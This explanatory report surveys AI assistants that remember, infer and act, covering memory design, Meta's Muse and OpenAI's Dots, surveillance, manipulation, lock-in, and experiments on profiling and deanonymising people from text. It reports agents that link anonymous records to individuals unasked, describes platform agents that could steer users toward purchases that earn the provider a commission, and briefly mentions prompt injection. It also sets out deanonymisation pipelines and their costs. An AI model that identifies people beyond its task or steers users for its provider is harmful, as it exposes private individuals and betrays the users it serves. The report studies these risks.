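# AI systems that remember, infer and act: the risks of surveillance, manipulation and dependency

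## What it means for an AI system to remember, infer and act

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Early versions kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Since 2024 their providers have added records that carry over between conversations and, more recently, the ability to act in a user's name, such as by sending an email or requesting a refund. The assistants can also work out facts about people that those people never stated. These abilities make an assistant more useful, but they also mean that one system may hold a long record of someone's life, draw conclusions from it and act through that person's accounts. This could make the person easier to watch and to steer, and less able to manage without the system.

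### Language models and memory

Each assistant is built around a large language model, a program that its developers train on large amounts of text and that produces text in reply to text. Training sets the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers that do not change when a user types something. The model produces each reply from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, and keeps nothing afterwards. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) describes every apparent act of remembering as "engineering around the model."

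That is true even within a single conversation. When a user sends a fifth message, the application sends it to the model along with the earlier messages or a summary of them. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, compare this to handing the model its notes over and over. Early models could take in 1,000 to 2,000 tokens at once (a token is a word or part of one), while Blashki (2026), in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, puts the largest current context windows, the text a model can take in at once, at one or two million tokens, enough for months of conversation. Models can still overlook details in the middle of a long input, and the window's contents do not carry over to a new conversation by themselves.

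An assistant therefore needs files or a database outside the model to store persistent memory, meaning information about a user that it keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy. In most designs, her case would go roughly as follows.

1. She mentions the allergy while asking about something else. The system picks the fact out, either because she asked it to or because a model scans conversations for details worth keeping.
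2. The system writes a short note to storage. Many systems also store an embedding of the note, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Weeks later she asks for dinner ideas and says nothing about gluten. The system searches its notes for any that bear on the request. Embeddings allow a match on meaning, so the note can turn up even if it shares no words with her question.
4. The system copies the note into the context window beside her question, and the model produces suggestions that fit both.

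A system that remembers has to keep its notes about a user current. If she moves from Delhi to Chicago, it should suggest restaurants in Chicago, so the software has to replace old notes, merge them or let them expire.

ChatGPT has two forms of memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories as separate items that the user asked for or that ChatGPT stored as useful. The other form draws on past chats themselves, and what ChatGPT recalls from them can change over time. Saved memories came first, in 2024, and depended on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through many past conversations and writes a synthesis of them, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a much stronger version. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of that version, gives the example of a note that a user is going to Singapore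 in July, which the process later rewrites to record that the trip has happened. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 by OpenAI's own measurements, as reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

The change makes it harder for users to know what is in their own records. Users who dictated a list of notes had a fair idea of what was on it, but they don't dictate the synthesis, and the summary OpenAI shows them can leave things out. Deletion is also harder than it looks because the same fact may be in both a saved memory and an old chat, and removing one leaves the other in place. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both and to check their files and connected apps.

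Both forms of memory differ from what a model retains from its training data. When a model answers questions about a public figure without notes or a web search, it draws on patterns spread across its parameters, where no one can find and delete an individual entry. Memories are kept in ordinary storage, which the provider can search, correct and erase. However, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off, so what someone tells ChatGPT this year could help shape the parameters of a later model.

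### Inference

Inference here means working out facts about a person that the person did not state. (Engineers use the same word for the running of a model, which is a different matter.)

Suppose a man asks an assistant four questions in separate conversations over two months: which sugar-free drinks are best for constant thirst, how to stop getting up at night to use the bathroom, why his new glasses already seem blurry, and which running shoes suit feet that tingle. He never mentions an illness, and each question has many innocent explanations, but together they describe typical symptoms of diabetes. The model learned this pattern from its training text, where it appears many times, so it can readily produce the diagnosis once memory brings the four questions together in its context window.

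The conclusion may be wrong, since he may have been asking for his father. Loomba and Leong describe a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The memory system then records that the user no longer has the allergy. Once stored, such a mistake affects later answers as much as a true fact would. Blashki, a doctor, imagines an assistant that notices a user's questions shifting over three months towards stress, sleep and coping, and asks whether the user is all right. He finds the prospect of early warning exciting, but cautions that such readings are interpretations and that people readily accept an authoritative description of themselves.

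AI systems can make inferences about more than health. Journalists at Time reviewed the internal instructions of Muse, an assistant from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), the instructions direct Muse to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to work out which prompts they respond to. One sample note reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

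### Agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts with little supervision. The language model inside it only produces text, and a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands. Rijo describes a simple example, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude keep files. The model outputs a command such as "create" or "delete", and the developer's software carries it out. The same arrangement can run errands if the files are replaced with a web browser, a mailbox and a payment card.

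An agent works in a loop: it observes, chooses a tool, acts and observes again. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that dropped $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. An agent could handle this as follows. The program places the user's goal, a list of available tools and a receipt from the mailbox in the context window. The model produces a request to open the shop's website. The program opens the page and adds its text, including the lower price, to the window. Using this new information, the model requests the shop's price-match policy, and the program fetches it. The loop continues, and eventually the model produces a request for approval. Once the user agrees, the program submits the refund form.

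For this errand, the agent must be able to search the user's mail, use a browser, sign in to the shop and keep running while the user does something else. Those permissions allow much more than the errand requires. Software that can search a mailbox for a receipt can usually also search it for a letter from a hospital. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that users become more exposed as agents gain permissions, and that people hand over sensitive information in return for convenience. They also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will process, such as a web page or an email.

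### Muse and Dots

By late 2026 two of the largest technology companies were selling, or giving away, products that combine memory, inference and action.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, and people message it in an app or through WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). The number of accounts overstates how many people use Muse regularly. Around the start of October, just over 4 million people used it in some way each week, and about 3 million of them typed at least one request, according to internal data in The Information's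 *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

Meta says in *Introducing Muse* that users choose which apps to connect, and whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Meta keeps users' conversations away from its advertising systems, but it may use their interactions to train its AI models unless they opt out. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. This fee would give Meta a financial interest in what its users buy, even without advertisements.

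OpenAI's Dots are a close counterpart. OpenAI released them first to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan in September, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. A dot has its own computer and works across the apps that the user connects. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it begins with context from ChatGPT's memory, so a person who has chatted with ChatGPT for two years does not have to introduce themselves to a new dot. Users decide what the dot may do on its own. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Plus subscribers in the US can now approve purchases inside ChatGPT and that dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. In companies on the Enterprise plan, dots have been available by default since 18 November unless an administrator opts out.

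Memory alone reaches many more people than these agents do. OpenAI counts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions and has begun to extend its newer memory system to free users. In 2025 the technology site BGR reported that both kinds of ChatGPT memory were on by default everywhere except in the European Union and, for recall of past chats, some other European countries. OpenAI's current help page says only that controls vary by plan and region, so that default may have changed. The page also says that a "temporary" chat adds nothing to memory but can still draw on existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalised option before starting. Gemini and Claude also keep memories, and Rijo reports that Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, with a summary that the user can edit.

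### Surveillance, persuasion, manipulation and dependency

Surveillance is the systematic collection or analysis of information about people in order to monitor, judge or influence them. An assistant's memory is systematic, so whether it amounts to surveillance depends on its purpose, which can change after the information is collected. Notes that a provider gathered to improve dinner suggestions would be just as useful to an employer, a police force or a jealous partner who got access to them. Protective measures can raise the same problem. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the logs used to reconstruct an agent's mistakes may themselves be a form of surveillance.

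Persuasion is any change in someone's attitude or choice caused by a message, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses a person's own judgement through concealment, deception or exploiting a weakness. If an agent truthfully reports a cheaper broadband deal and the user switches, it has persuaded her but not manipulated her. The note about nudges after 10 PM is harder to classify. The timing serves the user's own aims if the nudge reminds her of a training plan she drew up herself and late evening is when she reads her messages. The nudge is manipulation if it suggests buying something and works because she is by then too tired to compare prices. A researcher can measure persuasion by asking people for their views before and after a message. That is not enough to show manipulation, which also requires evidence of how the message worked.

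Dependency means relying on a system in a way that is hard to stop or that weakens a person's other abilities, relationships or options. Heavy use alone does not qualify, since people rely on calendars every day without harm. The word covers three different problems, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Emotional dependency is relying on an assistant for comfort or company so much that losing it would be distressing or human relationships suffer. Cognitive dependency is a loss of skill or judgement through disuse. Blashki describes a mild case of his own. ChatGPT presented him with a portrait of his year, based on 909 conversations, and it bothered him afterwards that he had accepted it without question. Practical dependency is the difficulty of leaving. After a few years an assistant may hold a user's preferences, passwords and half-finished projects, and a rival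 product would start with none of them. This can happen to someone who feels no attachment to the assistant and has lost no skill. Export helps a little (Muse users can ask for a copy of its files), but the copy's usefulness depends on whether the next provider will accept it.

### Contextual integrity

These definitions leave open when it is wrong for an assistant to hold or pass on a fact. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity, under which privacy is kept when information flows as the norms of its original setting allow. A patient, for example, expects her doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to her employer. This is a better test than secrecy, because people want their assistants to know things.

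The usual form of the theory describes any flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

Meta advertises that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Suppose a guest emails her host to say she has coeliac disease, and the host's agent, which can read his email, later orders the food from a caterer.

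| Parameter | The guest's email to the host | The agent's order to the caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The guest | The host, through his agent |
| Recipient | The host | The caterer |
| Subject | The guest | The guest |
| Type of information | A health condition | A health condition |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, so that he can feed her safely | As part of an order, under the caterer's data policy |

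If the agent includes the guest's name and diagnosis, the flow probably breaks the norms of a dinner invitation. If it orders "one gluten-free meal", hardly anyone would object. The caterer still learns what it needs, but the message no longer identifies the guest or discloses an illness. The agent's own memory is a separate flow with its own recipient. Time found that Muse keeps notes on people its users mention, and the guest never chose to use Muse. There is no firm custom yet about what a friend's software may keep. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the test for new practices like this is whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

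Inference fits the scheme less neatly. In the diabetes example, the man sent four questions about drinks, sleep, glasses and shoes, but nobody sent the word "diabetes". It is more useful to count the conclusion as a new flow, from the system that produced it to whoever can consult the record, than to say there was no flow to judge. The new flow can then be tested against the norms under which he asked his questions. Someone who asks about running shoes expects advice about them and has no reason to expect an entry about his health in a file that an agent will later use on his behalf.

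## Arguments that the three abilities reinforce one another

Combining memory, inference and action raises concern because each supplies something the others lack. Memory gives a system more to infer from, an agent acts on those inferences, and its actions create new records to remember. Writers on the subject make four main arguments, about the cost of watching people, the growth of disclosure, the loyalty of agents and the difficulty of leaving a system. These are largely independent, so someone could accept that AI makes surveillance cheap and still doubt that memory makes leaving harder.

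### The cost of watching people

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that police had carried out a search when they fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following a car for a month took a large team, so police rarely did it.

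Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* that covertly following someone with five cars for 28 days cost about $184,800, or $275 an hour, while using a GPS tracker cost $240, or 36 cents an hour. These figures cover only the collection of locations. They exclude the costs of reviewing the data and acting on it, which AI could now reduce.

In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they meet, from spying, which captures what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap long ago, but spying still required someone to listen. Bankston and Soltani put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. At that rate, listening to two hours of one person's conversation a day for 28 days would cost about $2,800, and doing the same for a million people would cost about $2.8 billion. A language model can summarise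 the same conversations, sort them by topic and search them months later for everyone who mentioned a protest. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) points out that people can now also ask an AI system questions about video footage in ordinary language.

Much of the personal data these systems could use is already for sale. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic noted that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. It warned that AI can assemble such scattered data into a picture of anyone's life.

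Agents also reduce the labour needed to act on the data. An office that identifies 40,000 likely protesters does not have the staff to write to each of them or re-examine each one's benefit claim, but a group of agents could do both without any person reading the files. Some philosophers, including Kevin Macnish, hold that a machine's collection of data does not in itself reduce privacy, because nobody has understood the information. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) reply that people can still suffer the consequences, for example if software uses personal information to turn down a mortgage application.

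The best objection is that the law can replace the limits that high costs once placed on surveillance. Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for US courts that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the one it replaces. Schneier is pessimistic about legal limits because he thinks governments did nothing to stop mass surveillance. His claim is too strong, given the *Jones* ruling and European data-protection law, but neither stopped the trade in personal data that Anthropic describes.

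Mistakes also cost money. If a system wrongly flags 1% of a million innocent people, an institution that cares about accuracy will still have to pay someone to check those 10,000 cases. The labour-cost argument is therefore most worrying when an institution is willing to tolerate such mistakes.

### The disclosure loop

Police had to go out and collect Jones's movements, whereas people give an assistant information about themselves because they want its help. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, describe how this could feed on itself. Let U be the user's situation (her goals, commitments and moods), H the history of everything the system has observed, and A the action it takes. Since the system knows the user only through H,

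I(U; A) ≤ I(U; H)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, the system's actions cannot reflect the user's situation more closely than its records do. A better model can make better use of those records, but it cannot add to what they contain about her. An assistant that sees only a calendar can spot two clashing meetings, but it learns little about whether the user is exhausted. A provider that wants to offer more personal help will eventually need to observe more.

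After each answer, the user can share more, share less or carry on as before. If good answers lead her to share more, the next answers can be better still. Talebirad and colleagues cite a trial lasting several weeks in which people who told a chatbot more about their circumstances received more specific suggestions. Register and colleagues add two psychological reasons people share more. People grow comfortable with a system that converses fluently and seems to reciprocate, and some get so tired of managing their privacy that they stop trying.

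Agents could speed this up, because connecting an account discloses information in bulk. A user who types facts into a chat chooses which ones to share, but if she connects her mailbox so that an agent can find a receipt, she may hand over ten years of emails, including what other people wrote to her.

The loop can also run in reverse. Poor recommendations and privacy worries made some people in the same trial less willing to use the chatbot or tell it things. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that an assistant may need many successes to gain access to a source of data and may lose it after one serious failure. Memory itself may also discourage disclosure. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) observes that friends can forgive and change partly because both sides forget, and that a user who expects an AI system to remember everything may censor herself.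 Register and colleagues also cite studies in which discomfort reduced disclosure, and they call their predictions tentative. Quite possibly both effects are real, and people share more about everyday matters such as recipes but less about private ones such as their marriages.

Talebirad and colleagues give a small example of the loop in practice. One of them used their prototype for six months, writing 24 daily logs in January, 9 in February and 30 or 31 in each of the last two months. The user also gave it calendar and financial information during that time. This fits the theory, but the user helped design the system and so is not typical.

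More disclosure is not necessarily bad. Talebirad and colleagues call a system's gain in access or engagement "extractive" if the user, on reflection, does not judge the system more helpful. Her immediate ratings may not reveal this, because people can rate flattery highly.

### Divided loyalty

Whether a detailed record helps the person it describes depends on the system's goal. Talebirad and colleagues imagine a student who has been drifting away from her goals for weeks. An assistant working for her could point this out, while one working for advertisers could use it to sell her things. She gives the assistant instructions, but the provider trains or chooses the model, writes the standing instructions and sets the defaults.

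*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) defines a "platform agent" as one that a platform company controls and designs to serve the company's interests. The paper contrasts a lawyer, who represents one side, with a go-between, who deals with both. Today's large online platforms are go-betweens that take a cut, but their power over any one person is limited. Their targeted advertising works on only a small fraction of a very large audience. An agent with years of one person's history could tailor its approach to that person. It would also take over the comparison shopping that might have alerted them to a bad deal.

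Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* gives the example of Layla, who signs up for a boxing class. Her assistant offers a few choices of equipment that fit her budget and will arrive in time. She wonders whether these are good products or just the advertised ones, but she is in a hurry and buys anyway. The assistant need not have told her anything false. If two pairs of gloves suit her equally well and only one earns the provider a commission, the provider gains by listing that pair first, and Layla has no practical way to find out. Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse would create this kind of incentive, although it is not evidence that Muse steers anyone.

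A company can also use the record against the user in a dispute. Dorri and Zwick describe a customer who contests the refusal of a loan. The company can quote from its archive of conversations with him, while he has only his memory of them.

Conflicts of interest are common in business, however, and companies do not always exploit them. In 2017 Google said it would stop reading Gmail messages to target advertisements. Schneier thinks it stopped because the data were too poor to be useful and expects better AI to bring the practice back, though he is guessing at Google's motives. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions has good reason to keep its users happy. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that shops and news sites may block platform agents, and that agents may prove too unreliable to handle so much of people's lives. Providers' divided interests are easy to show, but showing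 that they harm users requires evidence about what the providers' agents recommend and do.

### Lock-in

A user who suspects her agent of disloyalty can switch to another, unless switching is too difficult. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, argues that an assistant becomes more valuable as it learns more about one user, much as a telephone network becomes more valuable as more people join. He expects the value to grow faster than the memory but offers no data. Diminishing returns seem at least as likely, since the hundredth fact about someone's taste in food is probably worth less than the first.

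In a simple model, a user stays with her assistant as long as B, the advantage of a rival, is smaller than S, the cost of switching to it. Suppose the rival is worth $10 a month more to her and she looks two years ahead, so B is $240. Teaching it what her present assistant knows would take 20 hours, which she values at $15 an hour, so S is $300 and she stays with the worse product. Her present assistant could be worth up to $12.50 a month less to her than the rival before she had a reason to switch.

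If she can take a share p of the memory with her, the cost of switching falls to (1 − p)S. If she can move half, it drops to $150 and she leaves. She leaves whenever p is greater than 1 − B/S, which is 20% here. The share she needs rises as her history grows. The table assumes that each month of use adds $10 to S and that the rival's advantage stays at $240.

| Time with the assistant | Switching cost S | Without portability | Share she must be able to move |
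|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $120 | Leaves | None |
| 2½ years | $300 | Stays | More than 20% |
| 5 years | $600 | Stays | More than 60% |

Here p is a share of the memory's value, which may differ greatly from the corresponding share of its files. An exported list might include the user's address and allergies but omit the sense of her preferences that Kapoor and colleagues call tacit knowledge. The formula also leaves out switching costs other than memory. If $100 of the $300 comes from reconnecting accounts and learning new habits, moving half the memory lowers the cost only to $200.

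Portability may also have a drawback. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) models personal memory as something that takes no effort to copy but needs continual work from both the user and the provider to stay accurate. In this model, portability and competition give more services access to a person's memory now but reduce the amount of memory in the long run, because each additional use exposes the person it describes and weakens her reason to keep it up to date. That would hurt users who want excellent assistance, but it would benefit those who fear a long record. The paper also concludes that established providers will not offer portability voluntarily, though Muse's export option already seems to be a partial exception. The evidence comes from mathematical analysis and a simulated economy, so it does not show how large these effects would be among real users.

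The most serious objection to the lock-in argument is that inference and action could make switching easier. A rival agent with access to the same mailbox and calendar might infer in an afternoon most of what the old one had stored. The user could also ask her old assistant to write down everything in its memory, or use both assistants. Brcic suggests measuring how long a new assistant takes to perform as well as the old one. If it takes only an hour, memory does little to stop users from switching.

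### The case for the loyal agent

For many users, a detailed record is the reason to have an assistant. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an older person who misses a dose of medicine. A reminder helps if she forgot, but is little use if she is confused, has side effects or has decided not to take the drug. Distinguishing these cases requires memory and inference, and helping her requires action. Ding and colleagues would combine all three in a system that she can correct. They would judge it by its long-term effect on her health, abilities and independence, and would not count heavy use or dependence as success. Keeping track of one's own life may also bring benefits. Talebirad and colleagues cite a review of 138 randomised studies, which found that encouraging people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals.

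An agent that acts only for its user could also protect her from surveillance and manipulation. Kapoor and colleagues propose such "agent advocates", which would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. An agent advocate could visit a social network in the user's place and bring back her friends' posts without the advertising. It could also block trackers, deal directly with a seller's agent and gather messages from several services in one place, which would make each service easier to leave. A person can also check every contract and privacy policy before she agrees to it, using the same technology that lets a government search everyone's messages.

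Competition gives even a selfish provider a reason to treat its users well. If an agent keeps buying poor products, its user can return them, revoke the agent's access to her accounts and warn other people. The disclosure loop strengthens this incentive, because a provider that loses users' trust also loses the data that made its assistant useful. Where several companies offer assistants of similar quality, a company could easily lose more from abusing its users than it gains.

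This case depends on conditions that may not hold. Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody has found a way to ensure an agent's loyalty, and that a company selling advocates would face the same temptations as any other. They want public support for independent AI models, common technical standards and rules that stop platforms from excluding advocates. Legal duties of loyalty are another possible remedy. Competition also works best against abuse that users can see. Layla will notice if her gloves fall apart, but she probably won't notice if a commission decided which pair came first. Privacy International adds that a company that controls a phone's operating system can give its own assistant access that it denies to competitors.

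### Predictions

The arguments lead to predictions that evidence could confirm or refute separately. For instance, memory might make surveillance much easier without making AI systems any more persuasive.

1. AI makes it far cheaper to identify or profile a person from existing records, and institutions begin to examine people they would previously have left alone. If the cost falls and their behaviour does not change, something other than labour was holding them back.
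2. People disclose more to an assistant with memory than to the same assistant without it, and the gap widens over time. If self-censorship is stronger, they will disclose less.
3. A system that has personal information about someone changes that person's views or choices more than the same system without the information.
4. Over several weeks, memory and personalisation make users more attached to an assistant and more reliant on it.
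5. Agents favour options that benefit their providers over equally good alternatives, and users usually fail to notice.
6. When rival assistants are equally good, people with longer histories switch less often, and portable memory reduces the difference.
7. Agents under their users' control get them better deals, or reveal less about them, than agents under a platform's control. If they do neither, the case for the loyal agent is much weaker.

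## Experiments on identifying and profiling people from text

Controlled experiments can test part of the first prediction, that AI makes it far cheaper to identify or profile a person from existing records. Researchers have studied attribute inference, in which a model works out facts about a writer, such as age or occupation, and deanonymisation, in which it identifies the person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record.

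### Inferring attributes

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their forum posts. A skilled investigator could have spotted the same clues, but the models needed far less time and money.

Later tests used the records that AI assistants hold. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the messages contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are right)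 with recall (the share of all targets that it gets right) and has a maximum of 1.

Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it usually did so within the first 5% of the history, so a long memory adds little to these guesses. It typically needed 70% of the history to settle on the right age group.

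The model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. An assistant or advertiser that relied on these guesses would expose personal details about some people and describe others wrongly.

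*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes, including demographic and clinical details, from a single conversation. This was the most extreme case, so it is weak evidence of how much a typical conversation reveals.

Photographs and recordings also reveal personal information. In *VeilLens* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview located 40.2% of test photos to within half a kilometre, and 14.6% after a protective tool had masked revealing details. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models that interpret images and concluded that the main risk comes from their ability to reason about what they detect. That would explain why blurring faces is not enough, since a shop sign and a school badge can together identify a place or a family.

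The models in *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) judged speakers' gender correctly from their voices 93% of the time on average, and one reached 61% on income. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) reports an average of 81% across twelve attributes for one pair of models. Some of its tests used characters from television dramas, whose lines may reveal more than ordinary speech does. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) found that profiles built from guesses about a speaker still carried a privacy risk when some of the guesses were wrong.

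### Matching accounts to people

The most detailed study of deanonymisation is *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The team built three sets of accounts whose owners it already knew. In a blog post of the same title, Lermen explains that researchers do not want to expose people who are really anonymous, and could not check whether they had identified them correctly if they did.

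- **Hacker News and LinkedIn.** Some users of Hacker News, a technology forum, link to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The system then had to find the right account for each of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 candidates.
- **Reddit histories.** The researchers divided the comments of 5,000 users of Reddit, a discussion site, into an earlier and a later profile, leaving out a year in between. The system had to reunite them in a pool that also contained 5,000 other people's later profiles.
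- **Film discussions.** For 9,781 Reddit users, the system had to match what they wrote in the main film forum with what they wrote in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films.

A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, and an embedding search finds the candidates with the most similar summaries. A model then compares the most likely candidates. The system also estimates how plausible each match is and gives no answer when the match seems too weak. A stricter threshold produces fewer answers, but a larger share of them are correct.

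At a threshold where 90% of its answers were right, the system reunited 67% of the Reddit histories. The study's headline figure of 68% recall comes from the Hacker News test with only 1,000 candidates, and recall fell to 55% with all 89,000. In the film test, recall was 8.5% overall, ranging from 3% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. This fits the argument that memory gives a system more to infer from.

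Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had devised an older technique to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings. An adapted version found only 0.1% of the Hacker News matches and 0.4% of the Reddit ones at the same precision. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because the older technique needs structured data. In the Reddit test, its only input was the forums each person had used, while the language models read the comments. Summaries and an embedding search were enough to reach 38%, so a large part of the gain came from being able to use ordinary writing.

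The cost figures come from a separate experiment in which an agent searched the web for the person behind a profile. It attempted to identify 338 Hacker News users whose direct identifiers had been removed, naming 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The agent found only nine of 36 people who had discussed their careers on Reddit, so each success in that group cost $4 to $16. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work. Two hours would cost $100 at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani allowed for an FBI agent. The figures leave out the cost of building the system and checking its answers, but they strongly support the claim that identification has become cheaper.

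### When most accounts have no match

High precision in a test does not guarantee high precision in use. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 anonymous accounts and a list of named people that includes every account's owner. At 68% recall, the system identifies 6,800 accounts correctly. If its precision is 90%, those 6,800 are 90% of its answers, so it gives about 7,560 answers, of which about 760 are wrong.

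Usually, though, many of the accounts will belong to people who are not on the list. The system should give no answer for them, but it will sometimes pick a person who looks similar. Lermen and colleagues express the effect with a formula, which in simpler notation is

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. The system correctly identifies a share R of those accounts and wrongly identifies a share W of them. F is the share of accounts without a match for which it still names someone. In the example, R is 68% and W is about 7.6%. The table assumes F is 5%.

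| Accounts with a match, out of 10,000 | Right names | Wrong names, match existed | Wrong names, no match existed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,800 | 756 | 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 680 | 76 | 450 | 56% |
| 100 | 68 | 8 | 495 | 12% |

The system is equally capable in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer people to find and more chances to name the wrong person.

An attacker can respond by setting a stricter threshold. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. They acknowledge that such figures vary widely when matches are rare. This estimate is fragile because it requires no more than about one false identification per million unmatched accounts, and they tested only 5,000 unmatched accounts. If the real rate were one in 5,000, a test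 of that size would still show no errors more than a third of the time, and an attacker who searched a million accounts would get about 9 right names and 200 wrong ones.

### Linking people during ordinary tasks

Narayanan and Shmatikov's technique does much better on the kind of data they designed it for. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names for the Netflix Prize, a public competition. They drew groups of 1,000 customers, took a few ratings from each customer and altered some of the scores and dates. An agent then had to find the record that each set of ratings came from.

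Given only two ratings, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found 79.2% of the customers. The older technique found 56.0%, or 60.2% when the researchers allowed larger differences in dates. With eight ratings, both approaches found about 99%. Not every model beat the older technique, as Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found 53.3% with two ratings. The bigger change is in the labour required, because Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design and tune a specialised algorithm, while the agents worked from general instructions in ordinary language.

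Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents identify people without being asked to. Their benchmark, InferLink, consists of pairs of small invented tables, with exactly one person appearing in both. In one case, a user supplies a table of customers and a table of anonymous reviewers, and asks whether customers who write reviews spend more. The agent can answer without saying which customer wrote which reviews.

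Claude 4.5 nevertheless linked the two records in 46 of 60 such cases, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini in 24 and GPT-5 in 8. GPT-5 still completed most of the tasks, which suggests that the linking was largely unnecessary. Each table had only ten records, none of them about real people, so these rates may not carry over to a company's files. The results do show that a harmless request can lead to a harmful result, which matters for any agent that can read several of its user's accounts.

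The same researchers also tested real records. They took 40 search histories from the set AOL released without names in 2006, choosing ones that repeatedly mentioned particular places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. They then picked 30 revealing conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions belonging to their own group, and the agent correctly named one member. Both samples were too selective to show how often the agent would succeed on records in general.

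### Recognising the author of a single text

Some models can now name the writer of a text without web access or a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this by giving models one piece of writing at a time. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

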